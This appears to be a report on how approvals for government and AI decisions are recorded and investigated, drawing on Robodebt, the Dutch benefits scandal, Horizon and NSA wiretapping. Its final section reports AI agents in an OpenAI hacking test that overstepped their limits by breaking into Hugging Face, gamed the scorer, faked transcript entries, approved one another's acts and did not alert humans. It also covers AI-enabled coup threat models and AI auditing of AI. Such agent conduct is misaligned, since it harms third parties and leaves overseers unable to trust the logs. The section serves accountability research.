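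Holmes also used emails to test what witnesses said under oath. Scott Britton and Jason Ryman, the two officials who had worked on the idea from the start, testified that they had not known of the legal advice. But Withnell had emailed the objections to Britton, and Ryman had drafted a reply to them. Three Social Services officials denied knowing before January 2017 that the scheme used averaging. Holmes rejected their denials because they had attended a presentation in March 2016 whose slides showed the averaging.

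The scheme had survived an earlier investigation in which officials controlled what the investigator saw. In early 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about government, asked for the legal advice on the scheme. Social Services first supplied only a new opinion in favour of averaging. When the Ombudsman pressed for earlier advice, officials handed over the 2014 opinion but falsely claimed that the process had since changed to meet its concerns. The Ombudsman did not question the scheme's legality in his report, and ministers cited the report as proof that the scheme was lawful.

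Holmes could not settle every question of responsibility. Ryman had deleted mention of averaging from the Cabinet proposal, but said that either Withnell or Britton had told him to. Holmes could not conclude that Ryman or Britton had meant to mislead Cabinet. Officials from the two departments had discussed the idea at meetings in October 2014, but there were no minutes. A brief on the results of the 2015 pilot never reached Kathryn Campbell, the head of Human Services. Holmes thought Campbell might have preferred to hear the results orally, or staff might have been afraid to give her bad news. Malisa Golightly, the deputy who ran the project, had died before the hearings.

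### Two inquiries, two conclusions about the minister

Holmes found that Morrison had allowed Cabinet to be misled. He had signed a document warning that the scheme needed new legislation, and five weeks later he took a proposal to Cabinet stating that it did not. She thought he should have asked why. She also rejected as untrue his evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice.

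The National Anti-Corruption Commission reached a different conclusion in *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which examined whether Morrison and five officials had acted corruptly. It accepted that Morrison had seen no inconsistency between the two documents. Ministers relied on departments to resolve legal questions while developing a proposal, and treated the final version as a guarantee that the departments had done so. If Morrison had asked, officials would probably have told him that Social Services now understood the scheme better and was satisfied.

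The investigators also heard evidence that staff had long used averaging as a last resort. They said two Social Services officials came to accept that the scheme was no different in principle from this practice and needed no new law. Holmes had found it "not credible" that anyone closely involved could have believed this.

The extra documents the investigators obtained from the two departments largely duplicated those Holmes had seen, so the two inquiries disagreed mainly because of new testimony and how each weighed the evidence. The drafts and emails from 2015 deserve more weight than what witnesses with a stake in the outcome remembered ten years later. But the investigators also had a narrower question to answer. A minister can fail to check a proposal properly without being dishonest, and the investigators agreed with many of Holmes's criticisms of how officials had run the scheme.

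The investigators could establish only that the two officials changed their minds between 5 and 25 March 2015. If Social Services had written a short note recording who dropped the legal objection, when and why, Morrison could have read the reasons, and both inquiries could have judged whether they were genuine.

### Consequences for Australian officials

Holmes referred the six people to the anti-corruption commission in a sealed chapter. The commission decided in April 2024 not to investigate. After complaints, its inspector found that the commissioner had mishandled a conflict of interest, and an independent former judge reconsidered the decision. The investigation began in April 2025.

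Its March 2026 report found that two of the six had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. In 2015 Withnell had misled Social Services officials about averaging, and in 2017 Serena Wilson, a deputy head of Social Services, had misled the Ombudsman. The report cleared the other four, including Morrison and Campbell. The Australian Public Service Commission had found in 2024 that 12 current and former officials, including Campbell, had breached the public service's code of conduct.

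The anti-corruption commission did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution, partly because of how it had obtained its evidence. It can force witnesses to answer questions, but key admissions from its investigation were inadmissible in criminal proceedings, and the remaining evidence was too weak. This restriction protects people from having to convict themselves, but it also means that compelled testimony can establish what happened without helping to prosecute anyone. Emails and drafts are therefore especially valuable, because they exist before anyone has to testify.

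### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and ordered them to repay childcare benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error, and staff checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory.

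Staff used the model to help choose whom to check, but it did not set the penalty. Officials and courts read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit over a small mistake, such as a missing receipt. Staff also stopped benefits for whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency. An investigator who had only the model's log could therefore explain why an official opened a file, but not why the family then lost the whole benefit.

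The best-known document in the case is an internal memo written in March 2017 by Sandra Palmen, a senior lawyer at the tax authority. She wrote that the authority had acted wrongly towards parents who used one of those agencies and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice. Parliament, which later spent years asking about the affair, did not receive the memo until 2020.

That year a parliamentary committee questioned officials and ministers under oath. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, found that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and blamed the tax authority, ministers, parliament and the administrative courts. The committee also examined what ministers knew. It found that warnings had existed for years, that officials had passed information upwards poorly, and that the government had given parliament incomplete answers. The memo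 proves that the tax authority had a clear legal warning in 2017, but not that a minister had read it.

Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021, a month after the report. That April it released Cabinet minutes from 2019, after the broadcaster RTL Nieuws had reported on them. The minutes show ministers discussing how much to tell parliament. They are better evidence of what ministers knew than the ministers' later testimony, but they date from well after most of the harm.

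A full parliamentary inquiry into fraud policy published its report, *Blind to People and the Law*, in February 2024. It found that the government, parliament and the courts had all failed to respond to warnings about the harm, and that the same thing could happen again. Its broad account is probably fair, but it leaves the problem of many hands largely unresolved. Voters returned Rutte to office two months after his government resigned, and prosecutors declined to open a criminal case against the tax authority. Palmen joined the government in December 2024 as the junior minister responsible for compensating the parents.

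### Late disclosure in the Horizon Inquiry

The Post Office, which the British government owns, prosecuted hundreds of the people who ran its branches because its accounting software, Horizon, showed money missing. Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, contained faults that could create false shortfalls. Courts convicted more than 900 people, including those in cases brought by other prosecutors.

A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams gained the power to compel evidence in 2021, but the Post Office produced documents so late that Williams had to postpone important witnesses in 2023. He then began making his requests under a law that makes it a crime to withhold evidence.

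In July 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that an expert from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about known faults in the software, which put past convictions in doubt. People appealing against their convictions learned of this advice only in 2020. Paula Vennells, the chief executive from 2012 to 2019, testified that she had not seen the advice at the time and that colleagues had given her false assurances about the software. In a state-owned company or a ministry, a warning given to lawyers may never reach the person in charge, or that person may later be able to claim that it didn't.

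Williams's first volume, published in July 2025, found that some senior Post Office staff knew, or should have known, that the original version of Horizon could produce errors. It dealt mainly with the harm and compensation, and deferred the detailed question of who was to blame.

### Whether inquiries come too late

| | Robodebt | Dutch childcare benefits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Powers | Compulsory documents and testimony | Compulsory documents and testimony | The same, but only from 2021 |
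| First harm to main findings | 2015 to 2023 | Early 2010s to 2020 | About 2000 to 2025 |
| Most telling evidence | Successive drafts and the emails between them | A lawyer's memo, sworn testimony and Cabinet minutes | Legal advice from 2013 and internal emails |
| Sanctions | Two findings of corruption; breaches of the code of conduct | The government's resignation; fines for the tax authority | Vennells lost her honour; police are investigating |

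None of these inquiries stopped the harm it examined, and lawsuits were more useful to people facing false debts. Australia stopped raising debts from averaging alone in November 2019, nearly three years before Holmes began work, because a recipient had gone to court and the government's lawyers expected to lose. Court rulings that autumn and winter also softened the Dutch repayment rule and exposed the faults in Horizon.

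The inquiries had more effect on later government decisions. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law, and that departments attach any legal advice on the point. In February 2026 the government told the anti-corruption commission that these changes were in place. If departments had followed them in 2015, the 2014 legal advice would have gone to Cabinet with the proposal. These changes are worth a good deal compared with the A$33.6 million the inquiry cost (IPAA Queensland, *Unpacking the Robodebt Royal Commission*, 2023).

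Holmes also recommended that departments finalise draft legal advice within three months or record why they have not. In 2018 an outside law firm had sent Social Services a draft opinion that averaging was unlawful, and the department neither had it finalised nor acted on it. Without such a rule, an official can avoid an unwelcome legal opinion by never asking for the final version.

Progress elsewhere is slower. The government accepted all 56 numbered recommendations at least in principle, according to Services Australia, the successor to Human Services. It did not accept Holmes's closing call to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents, so another misleading proposal could also stay hidden until an inquiry demands it. *NACC’s report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026), by the member of parliament Kate Chaney, still called for stronger regulation of automated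 decisions nearly three years after Holmes's report.

Since July 2021, the Dutch government has published the civil servants' memos behind many of the decisions it sends to parliament. This would make it harder to keep a warning like Palmen's from parliament, if the warning reached a minister. In Britain, parliament passed a law quashing most of the Horizon convictions in May 2024, but a television drama that January probably did more than the inquiry to bring this about.

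Publishing advice also gives cautious officials a reason to give it orally. Holmes recommended standards for documenting important discussions as well as decisions. These standards would cover meetings like those of October 2014.

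## Leaks, official watchdogs, information requests and court disclosure

The Robodebt commission could read Cabinet papers because a government had set it up and given it that power. Governments can also decline to hold an inquiry, so evidence about who approved a programme often comes out when an employee tells a journalist or regulator, an inspector general investigates from inside the government, a citizen requests documents, or an injured person sues.

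### Warrantless wiretapping and its paperwork

In October 2001 President George W. Bush authorised the National Security Agency (NSA) to intercept some international communications to and from the United States without a court order, if one party was thought to be linked to al-Qaeda. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 normally required an order from a special court for such interception. The programme included other activities that the government kept secret for longer.

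The approvals were all in writing. According to the Offices of Inspectors General's *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009), Bush signed a new authorisation about every 45 days. Each time, intelligence staff wrote a memo on the terrorist threat, Justice Department lawyers reviewed it, and the attorney general certified the order "as to form and legality".

Despite the expiry dates, renewal was close to automatic. No CIA director refused to sign the threat memo. If a draft was not compelling, the agency's lawyers asked the analysts for more threat information or revisions. The memos ended with a paragraph recommending the surveillance, and a CIA official recalled that this paragraph first came from the White House. However, analysts who worked on later memos said the evidence of a threat was overwhelming.

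Hardly anyone could read the approvals. Bush personally decided which officials outside the operation could know about it. Until May 2003, John Yoo was the only lawyer with access in the Justice Department office that advises on the legality of presidential actions, and even his supervisor had none. Yoo's opinions did not accurately describe some of the secret activities, and the attorney general, John Ashcroft, later wrote that he had been certifying the programme under a "misimpression" of what it involved. An investigator with the file would have found Ashcroft's dated signature on every order, even though Ashcroft had not understood what he was approving.

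### The reauthorisation of March 2004

Yoo's successors found the flaws in his opinions and told the White House that parts of the programme had no legal basis. On 4 March 2004, a week before the authorisation expired, Ashcroft went into hospital. His deputy, James Comey, took over his powers and refused to certify a renewal.

On the evening of 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, took the document to Ashcroft in intensive care. Ashcroft told them that Comey was now the attorney general. Bush signed the order the next morning anyway, and Gonzales certified it in place of the Justice Department. No law required the department's certification, though Gonzales later said it helped reassure the NSA and the private companies involved.

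The new order also stated that the attorney general had already approved the same activities in earlier authorisations. Ashcroft complained that the statement was inappropriate, and later orders left it out. Comey and the FBI director, Robert Mueller, prepared to resign. On 17 March Bush changed or ended the activities that the department considered unsupported by law.

The inspectors general could reconstruct the hospital visit almost to the minute because Ashcroft's guards logged Gonzales and Card entering at 7:35 p.m. and leaving at 7:40. Mueller and a Justice Department lawyer also kept notes. The record of a White House briefing that afternoon is much weaker. Gonzales wrote that congressional leaders agreed the programme should continue, but three of those present later denied this.

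### From the leak to the inspectors general

A leak depends on someone who knows part of a secret and will risk prosecution to reveal it. Thomas Tamm, a Justice Department lawyer, had no access to the NSA's warrantless surveillance programme but noticed that the department was handling some surveillance applications unusually. He called The New York Times in 2004. The paper held its story for about a year at the administration's request and published it in December 2005. Tamm later identified himself as a source, and prosecutors did not charge him.

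Bush then acknowledged the interception of international communications but not the other activities. The leak had revealed material that no information request could have obtained, but it was limited to what the sources knew and the editors chose to print.

In July 2008 Congress ordered five inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of the agencies involved, to review the programme. They reported a year later, after interviewing about 200 people and reading the authorisations. But they could not compel former officials to talk, and Ashcroft, Yoo, Card, the vice president's counsel David Addington and the former CIA director George Tenet all declined or did not respond. The inspectors general therefore could not establish how Yoo had come to advise the White House directly, or how hard Ashcroft had pressed for more lawyers to have access.

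The public version of the inspectors general's report on the President's Surveillance Program omitted much of what they had found. It did include their conclusion that Gonzales had given Congress "inaccurate" and "misleading" testimony, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush-era surveillance went beyond wiretaps*. The Justice Department's watchdog released a partly declassified version of its full report in 2015, after The New York Times sued for it. EPIC's *Inspector Generals Release Report on President's Surveillance Program* (2009) recounts that the group filed an information request for the programme's legal opinions in December 2005 and had to sue. The government released several related memos only in March 2009.

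### Who could approve a drone strike

US freedom of information law lets anyone request a federal agency's records without giving a reason. The agency can withhold classified material, and the requester can ask a judge to review the refusal.

An agency may also refuse to confirm or deny that a record exists, which lawyers call a Glomar response. This is justified when admitting that the record exists would itself reveal a secret, such as the name of an informant. But it also leaves the requester unable to tell whether a record is secret or doesn't exist.

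For years the CIA refused to confirm or deny an "intelligence interest" in the drone strike programme. In 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that this refusal was unlawful, according to the American Civil Liberties Union, which had brought the case. An agency can still withhold the documents after such a ruling, and the case was dismissed in 2016.

A separate ACLU lawsuit, filed in 2015, obtained the rules for approving strikes outside war zones. The judge doubted that the government could withhold the whole document and ordered it to show her the text. The government chose to release a redacted version in August 2016, more than three years after President Obama issued the rules.

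The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) are unusually precise about approval. The head of the agency proposing to kill a named person could approve the killing only if the other relevant department heads agreed unanimously and the president had been told, and could not delegate the decision. If the target was American, or if the department heads disagreed and the agency still wanted to go ahead, the president decided. An official then sent out the decision in writing, with any conditions. Within 48 hours of a strike, the agency had to report in writing what had happened and why the strike had met the criteria.

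The rules were looser for other targets, such as vehicle bombs, than for identified individuals. The agency followed its own approval process, set out in a plan the president had approved, and the released text does not show who made the decision. The president could also approve exceptions. The ACLU noted that it was still unclear where the rules applied and whether the president had waived them in particular cases.

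The lawsuit revealed which office could approve a strike, but not who had approved any particular one. Even that information soon went out of date, because new rules from the White House (2017) replaced Obama's. According to the ACLU, the new rules passed presidential authority down to regional commanders. The public saw them only in 2021, after another lawsuit, and saw the Biden administration's version in 2023, again after a lawsuit.

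In 2014 another appeals court ordered the release of a Justice Department memo on killing Anwar al-Aulaqi, a US citizen. The memo explained why killing him would be lawful, but this legal advice was not a decision to kill him.

### New York's missing predictions

In June 2016 the Brennan Center, a legal research institute in New York, asked the city's police for records on predictive policing, which uses past data to estimate where crimes will occur. The police refused the whole request 15 days later. After a court order, they released about 2,600 pages between November 2018 and April 2019, according to the Brennan Center.

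The documents showed that the police had tried software from three companies in 2016 and then decided to build their own. The trial was free, like Clearview's trials, and one draft agreement called it a "gift". The Brennan Center's *NYPD Predictive Policing Timeline* (2021) identifies the office and the committee that designed the trial, but lists no document approving the in-house system for use.

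The police had withheld the trial results partly as trade secrets, arguing that the companies expected confidentiality and that disclosure would put off future suppliers. In *Brennan Ctr. for Justice v New York City Police Dept*, Judge Jaffe (2017) rejected the trade-secret claim for the sales material and emails. The police official who made the claim had offered no facts about the market, and a confidentiality agreement did not prove that disclosure would harm a company. She decided to read the trial results herself before ruling on them. A federal agency might now find such records easier to withhold, because since a 2019 Supreme Court decision it need not show substantial harm to a supplier's competitive position. The police had a better case for protecting the algorithm, which they said others could use to predict where officers would go. The Brennan Center dropped its request for the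 code.

The lawsuit was most useful for showing which records were missing. The police found no audits of the system, and the only policy they produced dated from 2009, before the system existed. An official swore that the system did not "store, maintain, or recreate past output predictions", so she could not supply most of them. Nobody can now check whether the missing predictions sent officers disproportionately to particular neighbourhoods.

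An agency's report that it found no records is weaker evidence than it appears, because New York law lets the agency certify that it searched diligently without describing the search or providing a statement from the person who did it. Jaffe accepted the certification except for the counterterrorism bureau, which the police had not searched. The police later searched the bureau and reported finding nothing. The Brennan Center's *Petitioner’s Reply Memorandum Of Law* (2025) shows the group back in court against the same police department, seeking documents in a case it filed in 2023.

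### The state secrets privilege

The state secrets privilege lets the US government withhold evidence from a lawsuit if disclosing it would endanger national security. The head of the responsible department must personally consider the matter and formally claim the privilege, so the refusal at least has a named approver. The court may dismiss the case if it cannot continue without the evidence or without risking disclosure of the secret.

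The Supreme Court established the modern rule on state secrets in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953), after widows of men killed in a military plane crash asked for the accident report. The justices upheld the government's refusal to release the report without reading it themselves. The report, made public decades later, described maintenance failures but contained little about the secret equipment on board. A later court still declined to find that the Air Force had deceived the justices.

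The privilege also protected the wiretapping programme. A trial judge ruled the programme unconstitutional in 2006, but an appeals court threw out the case the next year because the evidence the plaintiffs needed to prove that the NSA had intercepted their communications was secret. The pharmacist in the opening example could face the same obstacle. If she had no evidence that the tool had ranked her, a court might never get as far as asking who had approved it.

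### Whistleblowers at AI companies

The privilege protects government secrets, while employees of AI companies more often face confidentiality agreements and the risk of losing their jobs. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from punishing or silencing certain staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. These staff can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

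These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents. Other employees have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking, and a missing approval would not always count as lawbreaking. SB 53 penalises large developers that do not follow their own published frameworks, so an employee could report a company for skipping a safety review it had committed to in its framework. But if the framework did not require a named approver, the company would not break any rule by leaving the name out.

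The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more people, including contractors, former staff and job applicants. Since August 2026 it has covered breaches of the AI Act, and the EU's AI Office accepts anonymous reports. A whistleblower can go public if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent. But the directive does not override national rules on classified information, and the AI Act's exemption for defence and national security still applies.

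The United States has no equivalent federal law for AI companies. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bipartisan bill introduced in May 2025, would protect employees and contractors who report security flaws or serious dangers to regulators or Congress. It was still in committee at the end of 2025, with no sign since that it has passed.

People with security clearances have fewer channels for reporting concerns. An intelligence employee or contractor with an "urgent concern" can take it to an inspector general, who has 14 days to judge whether it is credible. The agency's head then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Employees who want to contact the committees directly must first tell the inspector general and follow the agency head's instructions for making contact securely. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a complaint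 about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, even though the inspector general had found it credible and urgent. Congress received it only after the dispute became public.

Forethought recommends making it easier for national security staff to speak to Congress. This would matter most for a security-cleared engineer at an AI supplier, who may be the only person able to see both the model's limits and the military's use of it.

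### Inspectors general and Congress since 2025

Inspectors general depend on the president for their jobs. On 24 January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Pentagon's, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. A federal judge ruled in September 2025 that the dismissals were unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors, partly because Trump could give notice and dismiss them again.

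The offices continued to publish critical reports after the dismissals. The Pentagon's inspector general has since reported on Hegseth's Signal messages and on the decline in the department's work on civilian harm. The dismissals may still discourage an inspector from opening a case that would anger the president, and published reports would not show this. The defence secretary can also stop an investigation that touches on operational plans or intelligence, though Congress must be told.

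Congress has lost some of its informal access to the Pentagon. In October 2025 Hegseth ordered most Pentagon staff to deal with Congress through a central office. The department said this would improve coordination, but it makes it harder for committee staff to phone an officer and ask who approved something. Even the senior Democrats who asked for a review of the Minab strike relied on public reports in their letter. Gulf News reports that they also wanted more of the inspectors' eventual findings published. Forethought points out that the party opposed to the president may soon control Congress, which would give Congress more reason to investigate.

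| Route | Speed | Reach into classified matters | Chance of naming the approver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak to the press | Four years for wiretapping | Whatever the source knows | Depends on the source |
| Inspector general | One year after Congress ordered the wiretapping review | Very good, unless an agency head intervenes | Good, but former officials can refuse to talk |
| Information request and lawsuit | Nearly three years for New York's police records | Redacted documents at best | Often an office, seldom a person |
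| Lawsuit over a harm | Usually years | Poor if the government claims state secrets | Good against companies |
| Urgent complaint by cleared staff | 21 days to reach Congress, on paper | Good, through approved channels | Depends on what the employee saw |

The routes work better together. The leak led to lawsuits and eventually to the inspectors' review, and a further lawsuit then made more of their report public.

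### Whether exposure makes officials write less down

Officials have long warned that if outsiders can obtain records, staff will stop making them. Some people avoid lasting records, as Google's disappearing chats and Hegseth's Signal group suggest. It is harder to establish how much of this avoidance results from freedom of information laws.

Robert Hazell, Ben Worthy and Mark Glover of University College London examined the British law's effects in *The Impact of the Freedom of Information Act on Central Government in the UK* (2010), drawing largely on interviews. They found little evidence that the law had reduced record-keeping. Many officials thought that having no record of a decision was riskier than having to release the record. The finding is reassuring but not conclusive, since officials may be reluctant to admit that they avoid keeping records.

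Better evidence on how people behave comes from the US Federal Reserve. Until 1993, members of its interest-rate committee did not know that transcripts of their meetings survived. That year, the bank agreed to publish them after a delay. *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), by Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat, found that less experienced members then came better prepared but took less part in open debate. The objection therefore has some force for discussions, in which people need to be able to suggest bad ideas. But the Federal Reserve recorded its meetings both before and after the change, so the study can't show whether officials with a choice would have written less.

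The argument is much weaker for the decision itself, because a short entry giving the approver, the date and the limits contains no candid advice. Information laws also commonly protect internal advice, and Jaffe was prepared to black out the New York police's deliberations while releasing the rest.

Officials who expect scrutiny may also want a record to protect themselves. Gonzales told the inspectors general that one reason for having the attorney general approve the wiretapping was that the approval would be valuable if Congress or an inspector general later reviewed the programme.

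## What the logs of AI agents reveal about human approval

The inspectors general could reconstruct the wiretapping dispute of March 2004 largely because officials had objected and taken notes. An agency that replaces those officials with AI agents loses anyone who might refuse an order or describe it later, but it gains a detailed log of what the agents did. An attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows how far such a log can make up for the missing people.

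### Lost witnesses and automatic records

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, starts from the point that even dictators need soldiers and civil servants to carry out their orders, and any of these people can refuse. Much more advanced AI could remove this check if leaders replaced their staff with systems loyal only to them. It could also let leaders develop weapons without employing anyone who might blow the whistle.

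Forethought does not expect such loyalty by default, because there will be pressure to make government systems obey the law. But a vague instruction could be enough to produce it. In one Forethought scenario, a military robot must follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody has specified which comes first.

A later article from Forethought gives the example of South Korea's constitutional crisis in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse. A refusal also creates evidence, because the officer can tell a court who gave the order and in what words. A superior who still wants to go ahead has to find someone else to carry out the order.

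The same article gives the main reply to this argument, which is that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people. They "think out loud", meaning that they produce text while working through a problem, and they create records as they work. Other AI systems can search those records for suspicious behaviour, whereas an official who privately decides to go along with a bad order leaves nothing comparable to search.

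The reply addresses the loss of testimony better than the loss of refusals. A commander can stop an unlawful act by refusing to carry it out, but an auditor may not read the log until the harm is done. The person who gave the order may also control the log.

### What investigators could reconstruct

In July 2026 OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can hack software. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without internet access, and to attack one assigned target through one specified weakness. Many of the tasks turned out to be impossible. Agents looking for a way to cheat found they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. They then reached the internet and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

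Two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 agents joined the attack. The investigators traced the main message board to a single agent, which had asked for help with an impossible task. They also looked for the agents behind 100 randomly chosen messages, and concluded from this that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity.

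The transcripts also contain clear evidence that some agents knew they were exceeding their authority. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra", meaning Hugging Face's systems.

Outsiders could also question the company's explanation because they had access to the transcripts. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions online. Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked in order to fool it. The two motives overlap. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier judged that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts.

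Hugging Face could learn much less from its own records. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events without knowing which model was behind them. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July and OpenAI came forward five days later. The companies had linked the attack to OpenAI's agents on 20 July, when OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in. As with Clearview's search counts, the answer came from comparing two organisations' records.

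### How far the logs can be trusted

The agents had a motive to falsify their records because they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. At least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, contain faked entries in which an agent appears to run a command but the result shown is false. Wijk and colleagues found only small, obvious tests of this technique, and no sign that any agent had rewritten earlier entries. They could not rule it out, partly because agents gained further control of OpenAI's systems after the period they examined. Most transcripts were also missing a little of the agent's activity.

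The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate most of the reading to other AI agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time and often adopted the point of view of the agent they were studying. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident they would have caught one. Forethought's idea of using AI to audit AI worked well enough to produce a detailed history in six days, but the auditor should be independent of the systems under review.

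OpenAI also set the dates the investigation covered and could redact non-public information. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

### Agents that knew and did not report

A scan of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Of 533 agents active on the board before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. One acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

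One exception was an agent that decided to stay out of the attack because it considered the attack malicious. Another agent vetoed a plan to email a real researcher for access to a dataset, and the agent that proposed it dropped the plan. These refusals show that the models could recognise a limit, but they did little to slow the attack, and no person at OpenAI heard about them at the time.

This supports the argument about lost witnesses, though the agents had no obvious way to raise the alarm. One considered notifying someone but concluded that there was no user to tell. A channel for reporting misconduct might have helped. The attack is also a poor test of the South Korean example. The agents were breaking limits that people had set, and nobody had ordered them to do something unlawful, so the attack doesn't show whether such a model would refuse a general's unlawful order.

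Interviews were still useful. Wijk and colleagues spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. One pointed out that the company had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they took instructions from strangers on the board.

### Who approved the test

OpenAI's report gives the times of the attack's main events to the minute, but it does not name anyone who approved the test, chose its settings or agreed to switch off safeguards. It explains that the safeguards were off because the company wanted to measure the models' full hacking ability. It also says that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and a board committee oversaw the investigation and repairs, but that does not establish whether either body had reviewed the test beforehand.

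The most important missing approval is the one for restarting the tests. On 27 June a monitoring tool detected suspicious activity, which staff linked to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the software store as a message board. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On 5 July, after the store had crashed, responders found that someone or something had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI took the store offline, fixed the weaknesses it had found and replaced the store with a fresh copy.

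Testing restarted on 7 July, the day before agents set up the board they used in the attack. Wijk and colleagues write that "OpenAI gave approval to restart experiments". OpenAI says only that the work "resumed". The restart was evidently approved, but neither account includes the approver's post, the conditions of the approval or the information used to make the decision.

That information matters because OpenAI says the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware at that time of the message board or its significance. The on-call staff had known about it for more than a week. If the approver had read their findings, restarting looks careless. If the findings never reached the approver, the failure resembles the Dutch benefits scandal, where Sandra Palmen's warning stayed with her superiors. Under Thompson's test, the approver's ignorance might then be an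 excuse, but someone else would have to explain why nobody passed the findings on.

The independent investigation did not examine who had approved the test. Its seven questions covered the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and whether the test itself had contributed. METR had earlier proposed, according to The Decoder, that such inquiries establish which safeguards were active, but the effectiveness of the safeguards was outside this investigation's scope. Investigators could also have asked who had approved the restart and what they had read. If OpenAI had written a record of this, a single page would have been enough to answer the question.

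There is a reasonable case for leaving names out of a public technical report, since staff may be more willing to admit mistakes if they do not expect the press to blame them. Publishing a job title and a list of the documents considered, instead of a name, would protect them almost as well. OpenAI may hold such a record internally. The company has promised to "clarify decision rights" for future incidents, including who can pause work and who can approve restoring it. Its examples would cover a restart like the one on 7 July, but they do not mention the first approval of a risky test or the decision to disable safeguards.

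### Agents that authorised one another

The agents' messages contain many approvals. To avoid disrupting each other's work, the agents adopted terms such as "GO", "HOLD" and "VETO", and some posted messages authorising others to act. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, at least 19 began using cryptographic signatures, which let readers verify which agent had sent a message.

A valid signature on an approval message shows who sent it, but not that the sender had the authority to approve anything. No person had given these agents the power to approve an attack, so even an unbroken chain of signed approvals among them would not trace back to a human who authorised it. In at least one case, the agent apparently acted on the message without checking its signature.

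AI auditors can make the same mistake. One agent had submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description. When Wijk and colleagues had an analysis agent review the episode, it suggested the behaviour might be less worrying because the other agents on the board had approved it. An auditor needs a separate list of the people who can grant authority, and should disregard any approval it cannot trace to one of them.

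### Approved, vaguely approved and unapproved acts

A human may have specifically approved an agent's action, given an approval so vague that it covered the action without anyone considering it, or given no approval. The Hugging Face case contains examples of all three, and their log entries can look much the same.

| Status of the act | Example | What the log may show | What would settle the matter |
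|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | An agent attacks its assigned target by the specified method | A command and its result | The test plan, with its targets and permitted methods |
| Within a vague approval | Agents leave messages using access meant for installing software | An ordinary entry made with valid permissions | Whether the approval covered any use of the store or only installation |
| Unapproved | Agents break into Hugging Face | A login that the server accepted | The limits of the test, and a complete list of approvals |

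The message board is the hardest case to classify. OpenAI intended the agents to be isolated from one another, so it had not approved the messages. But the agents could post them using only the permissions for installing packages, so software that checked only permissions would have marked each entry as allowed.

The on-call staff knew about the messages when they advised on 27 June that the run did not need to be stopped. Someone reading the file later could take this advice as permission for the agents to keep exchanging messages. Whether it was permission depends on whether the staff had the power to give it and thought they were doing so. They may have meant only that the activity was not urgent.

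Whether a person approved an agent's act, and how clearly, affects who has to answer for the harm. If the act was approved, the approver should explain it. If it fell within a vague approval, investigators should look at whoever set the unclear limits. If nobody approved it, they need to ask who gave the agent the opportunity to act and what that person knew about the risk.

### When "the agent did it" is true

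OpenAI explained early on that its models had acted "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026), and the evidence supports this. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. But OpenAI's explanation covers only why the agents attacked, not the human decisions that made the attack possible.

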